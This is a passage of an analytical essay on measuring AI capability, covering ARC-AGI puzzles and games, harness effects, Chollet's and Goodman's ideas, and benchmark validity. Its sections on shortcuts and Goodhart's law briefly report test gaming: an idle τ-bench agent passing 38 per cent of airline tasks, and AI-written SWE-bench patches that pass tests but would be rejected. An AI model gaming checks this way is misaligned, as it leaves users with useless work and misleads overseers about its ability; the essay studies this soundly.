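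More of the usual scores won't decide the matter, but two kinds of experiment could.

| Explanation | Scores of models with equal budgets | Effect of training on one skill alone |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | Correlate | Improves performance on everything |
| Many overlapping abilities | Correlate where tests overlap | Improves performance on tasks that share parts with it |
| Separate abilities and rising budgets | Don't correlate | Improves only that skill |

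The second experiment is more convincing because it changes a model's training and observes the result. A laboratory could take copies of one model, give each the same amount of extra training on a different skill, and test every copy on all the skills. To distinguish between the first two explanations, it would need to include some skills that seem to have very little in common. If extra training in geometry improved a model's Welsh as much as its algebra, that would be strong evidence for a general ability.

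Claudiness is a rough natural version of this experiment. Anthropic concentrated on programming and agents, and its models didn't become outstanding at advanced mathematics. Epoch counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is slight partly because the second component measures strengths relative to a model's overall level. Training on code might have improved Claude's mathematics a lot and its programming even more, which would produce much the same result.

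There is some evidence for each answer. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict text began to beat specialised programs at many different language tasks, as one would expect if at least some of what they had learned was general. Companies now pay for training material made for particular industries. This suggests they don't expect general improvement to be enough, though the material might also help with other work.

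Epoch also suggests testing models on something unusual that no company has prepared for, and checking whether their scores correlate with their general capability. If they did, separate investment in every skill would be a much less likely explanation. It is hard to know what counts as unusual for a model, because outsiders rarely know what was in its training data. Bias is also a risk, because a new benchmark gets more attention when the best models do badly on it.

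## Is learning new tasks a better measure than doing many?

In 2019, François Chollet tried to build a test out of tasks that no developer could prepare for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by supplying knowledge or data. They can write what people have worked out about chess into a chess program. Given enough data, even a program that copies its answer from the most similar case on record will do well. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions that year after playing itself for the equivalent of about 45,000 years, while each champion had learned the game in less than a lifetime.

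If developers can make a system more skilled at a task by giving it more prior knowledge or experience, a tester needs to know how much of each it was given. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is how little prior knowledge and experience a system needs to become good at a new task.

### Chollet's formula

In simplified notation, the intelligence of a system is:

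$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{average}} \left[\, w_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{G_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

- The scope is the set of tasks the tester cares about, and w<sub>T</sub> is the value of reaching a required level of skill at task T.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice that gets the system to that level, and p<sub>C</sub> is its probability.
- G is the generalisation difficulty. It is the share of the solution that is missing from the simplest program that fits the practice examples. If the test only repeats the practice, G is zero.
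- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system had before it started.
- E is experience, the relevant information the system receives during practice, measured on the same scale. Information it already has doesn't count, but anything it forgets and has to see again counts twice.

Suppose two systems reach the same level of skill at a task for which G is 0.6. The first started with a fifth of the solution and learned the rest through practice, so its P + E is 0.2 + 0.8, or 1, and it scores 0.6. The second started with four fifths of the solution but kept forgetting what it saw, so its experience came to 2.2. Its P + E is 0.8 + 2.2, or 3, so it scores 0.2, although an ordinary benchmark would rate the two systems equal.

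Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because Chollet measures the solution by the length of the shortest program for it. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same problem. Chollet's formula also still requires a choice of tasks and weights. He accepted that intelligence always has a scope, and chose the range of tasks that humans can learn. His main addition is the denominator, which makes the score depend on a system's history as well as its outputs.

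A definition from psychology also emphasizes novelty. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, describe human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal", and define artificial intelligence in much the same way. By this definition, a model that passes a law exam after training on thousands of past questions would show achievement or expertise rather than intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai concluded that the evidence then available about AI pointed more to achievement and expertise than to intelligence.

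Their definition is easier to apply than Chollet's, because the tester only has to find a new goal and see whether the system reaches it. But it needs a rule for how new the goal must be. If a model has practised on a million puzzles, the next one may differ from them only in its details, as one addition problem differs from another. In Chollet's formula, newness is a matter of degree, because the million puzzles would raise P.

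### The first puzzles

Chollet couldn't calculate his measure, so he built a test meant to keep the denominator roughly constant. The test, now called ARC-AGI-1, has the same coloured-grid format as the later ConceptARC set. Its puzzles require only what he called core knowledge, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea of an object, which nearly everyone has from childhood. Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles secret.

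One of the public puzzles includes this pair of grids, in which G is green, Y is yellow and a dot is black:

```
Before           After
. . . . . .      . . . . . .
. . G . . .      . . G . . .
. G . G . .      . G Y G . .
. . G . G .      . . G Y G .
. . . G . .      . . . G . .
. . . . . .      . . . . . .
```

The rule is to turn black cells yellow if green cells enclose them. Green cells that touch only at their corners still make a closed wall. The solver fails if any cell in its answer is wrong.

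GPT-3 solved none of the test puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5 per cent in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. Chollet, quoted by the programmer Willison (2024), said that o3 adapted to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had.

OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. The benchmark's rules allowed this, and the test puzzles were different, but training on hundreds of these puzzles teaches a solver a lot about the kinds of rules their designers tend to use. Two systems can also reach the same score using very different amounts of resources. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the puzzles, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

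### Harder puzzles and the problem of practice

ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced a second version, ARC-AGI-2, which would keep the same format and be easy for people but harder for AI. Many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine several rules or have a rule that changes with the context, which makes them harder for programs that try huge numbers of short rules until one fits.

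"Easy for people" needs qualification, because the average human tester scored 60 per cent. AI passed that score within a year. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 per cent by itself, at $1.90 per puzzle. The news site The Decoder reports that the company Poetiq then scored 75 per cent by running the same model inside its own software. One observer objected that Poetiq's method was specific to these puzzles and might not help with real problems.

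In its analysis of the 2025 results, ARC Prize also described a model whose reasoning matched the digits in its puzzles to the right colours, although nobody had told it which digit stood for which colour. It had presumably seen many such puzzles in training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats this as a new form of contamination. Even if the test puzzles stay secret, they can lose much of their novelty, because a developer can generate any number of similar ones to train on. The winner of that year's competition, which scored 24.03 per cent, relied heavily on artificial training puzzles.

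Chollet's argument that training can raise a system's skill without improving its ability to generalize therefore applies to his own test. But practice can't fully explain a system's performance on the test, because a system that has learned a thousand rules still has to work out the next one from a few examples.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the related worry that the puzzles may measure aptitude for only one class of puzzle. ARC Prize's *Results* page provides some evidence for this. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 per cent on the first version of the puzzles and 81.7 per cent on the second, but 2.55 per cent on the third, which drops the old format.

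### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and some buttons. Nobody explains what the buttons do, which object the player controls or how to win. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, half of which ARC Prize reserves for its competition.

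The older puzzles give a solver worked examples and a known goal, which is to complete a grid. In the games, the solver has to explore, work out what the goal is and plan how to reach it. The games also let testers count moves. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical paper, defines *action efficiency* as the number of moves needed to solve an environment the solver has not seen before.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many actions a person needs, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 people in the published study. Everyone was playing a game for the first time. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. When an even number of people completed a level, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle values.

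If h is the baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took, its score on a completed level is:

$$S = \left[\min\left(1, \frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2$$

An AI that matches the baseline gets full marks. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an AI that takes twice as many actions gets only a quarter of the credit. One that takes three times as many gets a ninth. Later levels also count for more. If a game had seven levels weighted from 1 to 7, a player who finished only the first would get at most 1/28 of the marks, or 3.6 per cent. An AI can therefore succeed at part of a game and still get a very low score.

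People also score well below 100 per cent under this scoring. Suppose five people try a level. Four finish it, in 10, 20, 30 and 60 actions, and the fifth gives up. If the baseline is 30 actions, their scores are 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0, which average 65 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

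momom2, a critic writing on a web forum, complained that this method guarantees a high human score, punishes anything slower and prevents an AI from getting credit for superhuman play. Most of that is fair. ARC Prize has a good reason for counting actions, but 100 per cent represents a standard that the typical person doesn't meet across whole games. ARC Prize also advertised that humans can solve all of the games, and this is true only in the sense that some human solved each one.

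### From under 1 per cent to 100

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.51 per cent on the hidden games, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent two weeks later. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and began reporting both results.

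| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the three newer models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's results page doesn't list the harness used for Fable 5.2's score of 97.7 per cent, but it was presumably the provider's, as it was for the OpenAI and Google models.

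ARC Prize also runs competitions in which systems must work offline on limited hardware, so entrants can't use the leading companies' models. Faisal reports that four teams passed the 85 per cent target on ARC-AGI-2 in the results of 4 December 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent, almost four times the previous year's best. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, which left the $700,000 grand prize for that version unclaimed.

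### What should a model remember between moves?

OpenAI's models reason privately before each move, but in July the standard harness discarded that reasoning after every action. The model therefore had to work out the game again each time, using only its earlier moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI argued that this differed both from how it trains its models and from how they run in ChatGPT and Codex. It changed two settings to match those products, keeping the model's private reasoning and using *compaction*, which replaces old material with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The first score made the model look very weak, but the second is not very far below OpenAI's estimate of 48 per cent for the average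 human tester.

ARC Prize replied that a standard setup keeps comparisons fair, The Decoder reports. Its older reason for avoiding special harnesses was that it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who had built software around it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored under 1 per cent overall, but it got 97.1 per cent on one game with a harness that researchers had made by hand for that game, which they already knew (The Decoder).

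After GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize decided to publish scores from both the standard harness and the provider's harness. It explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the standard harness shows how models compare when they all have the same simple interface and must decide for themselves what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with those conditions. The provider's harness shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it.

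The size of the gap depends on how much reasoning the tester allows. These are four of the six settings that ARC Prize tried with GPT-6 Astra:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the provider's harness, extra reasoning made almost no difference. The last row is odd because the score rose by more than 60 points, even though a model that does no private reasoning has none to preserve. If that setting does switch private reasoning off, much of the improvement must come from something else in the harness, perhaps the way it stores the rest of the conversation.

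### The model or the whole system?

A model can't play a game without a harness, the software that passes it the screen and records its moves, so every score measures the model and harness together, even on the standard harness. That harness is simpler than the provider's, and it suits some models better than others. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness and loses by 2 on the provider's harness.

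The provider's harness seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking from one move to the next. Erasing a person's thoughts every few seconds would be a poor way to test their ability to learn. Gignac and Szodorai's definition also supports using this harness, since a system's *maximal* capacity is what it can do under good conditions.

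That argument doesn't justify every harness. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model work like a physicist by writing the rules of the game as a program, checking the program against what has happened so far, and using it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, both unmodified, it scored about 99 per cent on the public games. They ran the weaker model first, repeated the games on which it scored below 80 with the stronger one, and kept the better result. This raised the score somewhat, but the harness still made an enormous difference. Some of the credit for working like a physicist therefore belongs to the people who designed the harness.

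Chollet's formula suggests that anything in a harness that contains part of the solution should count as prior knowledge, whoever put it there. A memory for storing the model's reasoning contains nothing about any particular game, so it should add very little to P, while a map of a known game adds a lot. The physicist's method falls in between because it would be useful in many places but suits games with fixed rules particularly well. Testers can check how general a harness is by trying it on tasks its designers had never seen.

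GPT-6 Astra could also make some of these tools itself. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze game, then added others to handle fighting and moving guards. Since the model wrote these programs during the game, they are part of what it learned. ARC Prize still kept that test out of the human comparison because the people had no computer.

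### What the top score showed

With the provider's harness and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that solved the games would need to explore much more than people do. Instead, it found that frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as a person.

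Astra's notes in the standard harness support the view that it had worked out how the games operate. It invented a shorthand for the games, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for lengthening one coloured mechanism and then shortening another. A system only trying moves at random would have had no use for such a shorthand.

ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and had warned at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system has this ability. The games are small, their rules never change and each has a definite end, which is true of few situations in real life. ARC Prize is now working on a fourth version, which Faisal reports will test whether a system can come up with new ideas.

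This position is consistent, because 55 hidden games can't cover every skill. But it makes the test one-sided, since ARC Prize treats failure as evidence of a gap between AI and people and success as only a step towards closing it. Turing's test is one-sided in the opposite direction, because success counts for much more than failure. The harness results weaken even the evidence from failure, because settings accounted for a large part of the apparent gap when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in July.

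Action efficiency is also narrower than efficiency in general. *ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computation and risk as resources that an intelligent system should save, and uses the number of actions as a proxy for all four. The proxy works well for data and risk but not for computation, because ARC Prize doesn't count reasoning or other internal steps as actions. A system that computes for an hour before each move gets the same score as one that computes for a second, if they take the same number of actions.

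Cost gives a rough idea of the difference. Astra's score of 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so Astra cost about 27 times as much. That ratio will probably fall quickly. Most of a tester's fee pays for their time, and ARC Prize calculated that, at electricity prices, the energy a tester's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

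### Did anyone count the training?

Chollet's denominator includes both what a system knew before a game began and how much experience of the game it needed. The number of actions measures only the experience. ARC Prize's report on Astra gives its actions, time and costs, but no figure for its training.

Leaving out prior training is a large omission under the 2019 definition. A person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words by adulthood, whereas companies train models on trillions and can add any number of made-up games. Two systems that each finish a level in 20 actions get the same score, even if the first has played 100,000 similar games and the second has played none. Chollet's formula would rate the second far higher, and he criticized other benchmarks for rewarding both equally.

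ARC Prize can reply that its choice of games controls for prior knowledge. If a game needs only ideas that every adult has, and no developer has seen it, training can't supply much of the solution. People also bring a great deal to the games, including what they inherited through evolution and, for many, years of playing video games. And the formula counts only relevant information, so a trillion words about cooking and contract law would barely change P for a game about rotating coloured bars.

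The reply has some merit, but it depends on how different the hidden games are from anything in training, which outsiders can't check. Practice on similar puzzles made the second version much less novel, even though the secret set didn't leak. Developers can likewise model practice games on the 25 public ones. Astra's score doesn't show whether it learned to learn or became very skilled at working out small games.

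Ranking systems by how efficiently they learn can also produce strange results. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 per cent on that version, but it is vastly larger and had far more training. On those puzzles alone, the small model might be the more efficient learner. It would rank last if the tasks included writing a letter, so even a measure of learning depends heavily on which tasks the tester includes.

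A developer could measure the effect of practice directly by training two copies of a model, one with puzzles and games and one without, and then giving both new games. If only the practised copy did well, most of its score would have come from practice. When o3 broke the record on the first version of the benchmark in 2024, ARC Prize noted that it had not yet tested a copy without the puzzle training.

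## What does a score say about untested tasks?

Most people who look at a benchmark score want to know how the system will do on tasks outside the benchmark, such as a new game or an unusual contract dispute. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s why test results alone can't determine what to predict about such tasks.

### Goodman's riddle

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman invented the word "grue", which he defined using a future date. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before that date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

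Reynolds finds the same problem in benchmarks. Suppose a model does well on a legal benchmark in which every question comes with the text needed to answer it. The results fit "can reason about law" and "can answer questions of this format" equally well, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about how the model would handle a client's question that comes without the text.

More questions in the old format won't help. Suppose both descriptions predict that the model will get 90 per cent of them right. A tester who starts out thinking the descriptions equally likely will still think so after 1,000 questions. Now the tester sets ten requests that require a search for current law. If the model can reason about law, it should again succeed 90 per cent of the time, and if it has only learned the format, perhaps 30 per cent. It succeeds on eight. The odds in favour of legal reasoning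 become:

$$\frac{0.9^8 \times 0.1^2}{0.3^8 \times 0.7^2} = \frac{3^8}{7^2} \approx 134 \text{ to } 1$$

Ten new cases did what 1,000 old ones couldn't, because the two descriptions made different predictions about them.

Goodman's solution was to prefer words like "green", which people have often used to make successful predictions. This helps to explain why we can infer more from a person passing a bar exam than from a machine passing one. Thousands of people have passed bar exams and gone on to practise law, so employers know roughly how well someone who passes will do the job. Nobody has a record like that for a new AI model, and by the time they do, a newer model has usually replaced it.

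Adding subjects to a test battery helps less than it seems to. A model that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning might have a general ability, but Reynolds points out that it might instead depend on something the tests share, such as short tasks, familiar formats or having all the information at the start. A fifth subject in the same style wouldn't rule this out, so testers would have to change the style.

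### Two sound studies and a bad conclusion

Imagine that a law firm is considering a research tool built on the high-scoring model. The case for buying it has several steps. The model did well on the benchmark, so the tool should write good memos. Lawyers will check the memos, so few mistakes should reach clients. Reynolds's main point is that good evidence for each step may not add up to good evidence for the conclusion:

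$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

C₁ and C₂ are inferences, "Warr" means the evidence is strong enough to support an inference, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the chain from C₁ to C₂.

In one of Reynolds's examples, the model answers 90 per cent of the benchmark's questions correctly, and a separate study shows that lawyers catch 99 per cent of the citations that the tool invents. Both results are accurate, but the final memos could still be unreliable. Suppose the tool's search misses a controlling case, one that the court would have to follow, on 20 per cent of requests. A fifth of the memos would then go out with a serious defect that neither study could detect, because the benchmark involved no searching and the lawyers were looking only for invented citations.

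A chain can fail even when both studies cover the same drafts. Suppose two systems each handle 1,000 requests, and lawyers catch 90 per cent of all the defects.

| | Defective drafts | Caught by lawyers | Left in final memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| System with the low benchmark score | 400 | 392 | 8 |
| System with the high benchmark score | 100 | 58 | 42 |
| Both | 500 | 450 | 50 |

The better system writes far fewer bad drafts, as its benchmark score suggested. But its final memos contain 42 defects, rather than the 10 expected from the average catch rate, and the weaker system ends up safer. Reynolds suggests this could happen because a weak system mostly invents citations, which are easy to spot, while a strong one mostly leaves out cases without anyone noticing.

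Companies have made this kind of mistake. Some sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) because the tools looked up answers in a trusted database. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and others, which found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17 per cent of queries.

The firm could test the tool on its own work. Reynolds describes such a trial, with invented results, for an employment-law group in Ontario that will accept serious defects in at most 3 per cent of final memos. Of 200 memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable, 38 drafts had serious defects but only one final memo did. Of 200 memos on how much notice an employee should get, 52 drafts and 18 final memos had serious defects. An overall score for "employment law" would not show this difference.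 The firm can use the tool for termination clauses, provided it keeps the same software and checks, but not for notice periods.

This trial bypasses the benchmark. It doesn't show whether the model can reason about law, and the firm doesn't need to know. It also doesn't show that benchmark scores predict defects, because the firm tested only one system. Running a trial is a sensible way to decide on a purchase, but it is expensive, and a firm with different clients would have to run its own. People want a measure of general capability largely to avoid testing everything separately.

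### What evidence do benchmark designers give?

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that a limited set of tasks cannot represent general ability, and that benchmark designers routinely claimed more than their tasks allowed. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything, and the paper compares the limits of benchmarks to the impossibility of fitting the whole world in a museum.

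In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how benchmark designers support such claims. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, most of them from 2018 to 2024, and used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 522. From those, 29 experts chose 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one, and answered the same questions about each.

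About 22 per cent of the papers didn't define what their benchmark measured. Of those that did, 48 per cent used a contested definition, so the definition was missing or contested in about 59 per cent of all the papers. Nearly 47 per cent gave no evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of its subject, and only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks.

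These percentages are approximate, because two experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately. They may also make the benchmarks look more valid than they are. Bean and colleagues counted it as evidence of validity if the designers suggested that their tasks captured what users want. That is much weaker evidence than the tested network of predictions Freiesleben recommends. A contested definition isn't always a fault, though, since nobody has an uncontested definition of reasoning.

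Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Define what the benchmark measures, including what it leaves out.
- Remove or control for other demands, such as a difficult answer format.
- Choose items that represent the whole range of relevant tasks.
- Explain the limitations of any reused material.
- Check whether models have already seen the items, and keep some items secret.
- Report uncertainty when comparing models.
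- Study the errors to find out why models fail.
- Justify the claim that the benchmark measures its subject.

The advice about representative items is the most relevant to untested tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, and adding more competition questions wouldn't reveal that weakness.

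Even a test that passes the usual statistical checks can fail to predict behaviour. Reynolds describes work by Jung and others (2026), who gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for people. The models' scores on different questionnaires correlated much as psychological theory predicts. But the models' ranking by score did not match their ranking by behaviour on corresponding practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

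### How a high score can mislead

**Contamination** occurs when a model has seen test items, or very similar ones, during training. A model that has memorised a fifth of a benchmark and can solve half of the rest scores 60 per cent, but would score only 50 per cent on new items. Outsiders often have to trust developers to prevent this. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) recount how OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and then advertised o3's results on it. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. This makes the score harder to trust, although it doesn't show that OpenAI broke the promise.

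In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested models for contamination without access to their training data. They gave the models descriptions of bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real programming problems, and asked which file needed fixing. Without seeing the code or a list of the files, the models named the right file up to 76 per cent of the time, compared with at most 53 per cent for bugs from projects outside SWE-bench. Some descriptions presumably make the file easy to guess, but the 23-point difference suggests that the models remembered the SWE-bench projects. The experiment doesn't show how much memory adds to the benchmark score, since a model that finds the right file still has to fix the bug.

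Keeping the items secret gives only partial protection, because developers can train on imitations, as they did with the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

**Shortcuts**, like the wrong rules that happened to solve some ConceptARC puzzles, can also raise a score. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe a cruder one in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. In τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, some customers ask an airline for things its rules forbid. The agent should refuse, and the scoring software mainly checks that the booking records haven't changed. An agent that did nothing, and so would have been useless to any customer with a legitimate request, passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks.

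**Goodhart's law**, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. More accurately, it becomes a worse one, since it can keep some of its value. One way this happens is through selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tried 27 versions of its models on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, but chance moves each rating up or down, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, even though nobody has cheated. Meta also went further. Branford and Kraft quote its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, as saying that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

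Developers are especially tempted to train models to pass software tests, because they can reward passing code automatically. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, to review 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. METR adjusted this estimate for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68 per cent of a set of human-written changes that had already gone into the projects.

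The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current ones may do better. They also had no chance to respond to criticism, which a human programmer would have.

Goodhart's law is only one possible explanation for the gap. The tests check whether a program works, not whether the next programmer can read it, so some passing code would have been unacceptable even if nobody had trained a model on tests. If training is making the problem worse, the gap should widen as scores rise. METR's data suggest that it is widening, since test scores improved about 10 percentage points a year faster than the rate of acceptance by maintainers, but the estimate is too imprecise to be conclusive.

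### Rating what each item demands

An average score also doesn't show which items a system fails. In one experiment that Reynolds cites, researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Scores on individual items changed by nearly seven percentage points, but gains on some items cancelled losses on others, so the average typically changed by less than one point.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares a benchmark score to a high jumper's success rate. Knowing that she has cleared 85 per cent of her jumps doesn't help much in predicting her next one unless we also know how high the bar was. If we know that she can usually clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three.

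The most developed attempt to measure the height of the bar is by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their method has four steps:

1. Rate every test item on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person. A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.
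2. Give the items to a model and mark its answers.
3. For each scale, find the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. This is its ability on that scale. Only items on which no other demand is higher count towards it, so that a knowledge score doesn't suffer because the question was also a logic puzzle.
4. Train a simple statistical model on the ratings and results, and use it to predict whether the AI model will succeed on a new item.

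For example, a story may require the reader to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this task might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A model with an ability of 2 in understanding other minds would probably fail, however good it was at mathematics.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o give 18 ratings to each of 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, because people would have taken a very long time to do it. They gave GPT-4o detailed instructions with examples for every level. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those five people settled on after discussion.

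The choice of test items affects an ability on this scale much less than it affects an ordinary score. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, correctly answered 62 per cent of the items that mainly required knowledge of natural science, and had an ability of 4.3. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest items, the model's score would fall below 40 per cent, but its ability would still be 4.3.

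The ratings also show that benchmarks with similar names can be very different. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, notes that a model can score above 90 per cent on one test of "reasoning" and below 15 per cent on a more demanding one. Some of the dispute over whether AI can reason may therefore come from people having different tests in mind.

### How good are the predictions?

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models and used a statistic called AUROC to evaluate predictions of which items each model would get right. AUROC is the probability that the prediction method gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to a randomly chosen item it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Simple accuracy would be a poor measure here. OpenAI's o1 got 84 per cent of the items right, so always predicting success would be 84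 per cent accurate without distinguishing easy items from hard ones.

They compared their method with two others that work from the text of the question. One uses a language model trained for the purpose, and the other uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
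| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Items from unfamiliar tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Items from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The demand ratings predicted no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they predicted better on unfamiliar ones, where the word embeddings did no better than guessing. We would expect this if the other methods had partly learned what each benchmark's questions look like, while the ratings had captured something about why questions are hard.

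A result of 0.747 is still far from reliable, since it means that the method puts about one pair in four in the wrong order. The decline was also larger for models that reason at length before answering. For o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks, while for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, it fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Today's leading models are more like o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to a shortage of very hard items and gaps in the combinations of demands that their benchmarks cover. They expect better coverage to restore most of the loss, but haven't yet shown that it does.

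*Nature* published a version of the paper in April 2026. According to Microsoft's summary, the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 per cent accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. In the 2025 version, the method's AUROCs for those two models were 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks. If the 88 per cent figure comes from those AUROCs, it isn't the share of predictions that were correct.

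### Later work on demand scales

Several groups have since used or revised the scales, but this is not an independent test of the predictions. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem with the units. Each step up a scale was supposed to mean that about a tenth as many people could succeed, but nobody had checked this, so a 4 in knowledge might be much more common than a 4 in reasoning. Romero and colleagues used people's results on tests such as PISA, an international school assessment, and had a language model estimate how the whole world's population would have done. After this adjustment, current AI models' knowledge stood out further above their other abilities. The method's weak point is the language model's estimate, because it covers billions of people who never took the tests.

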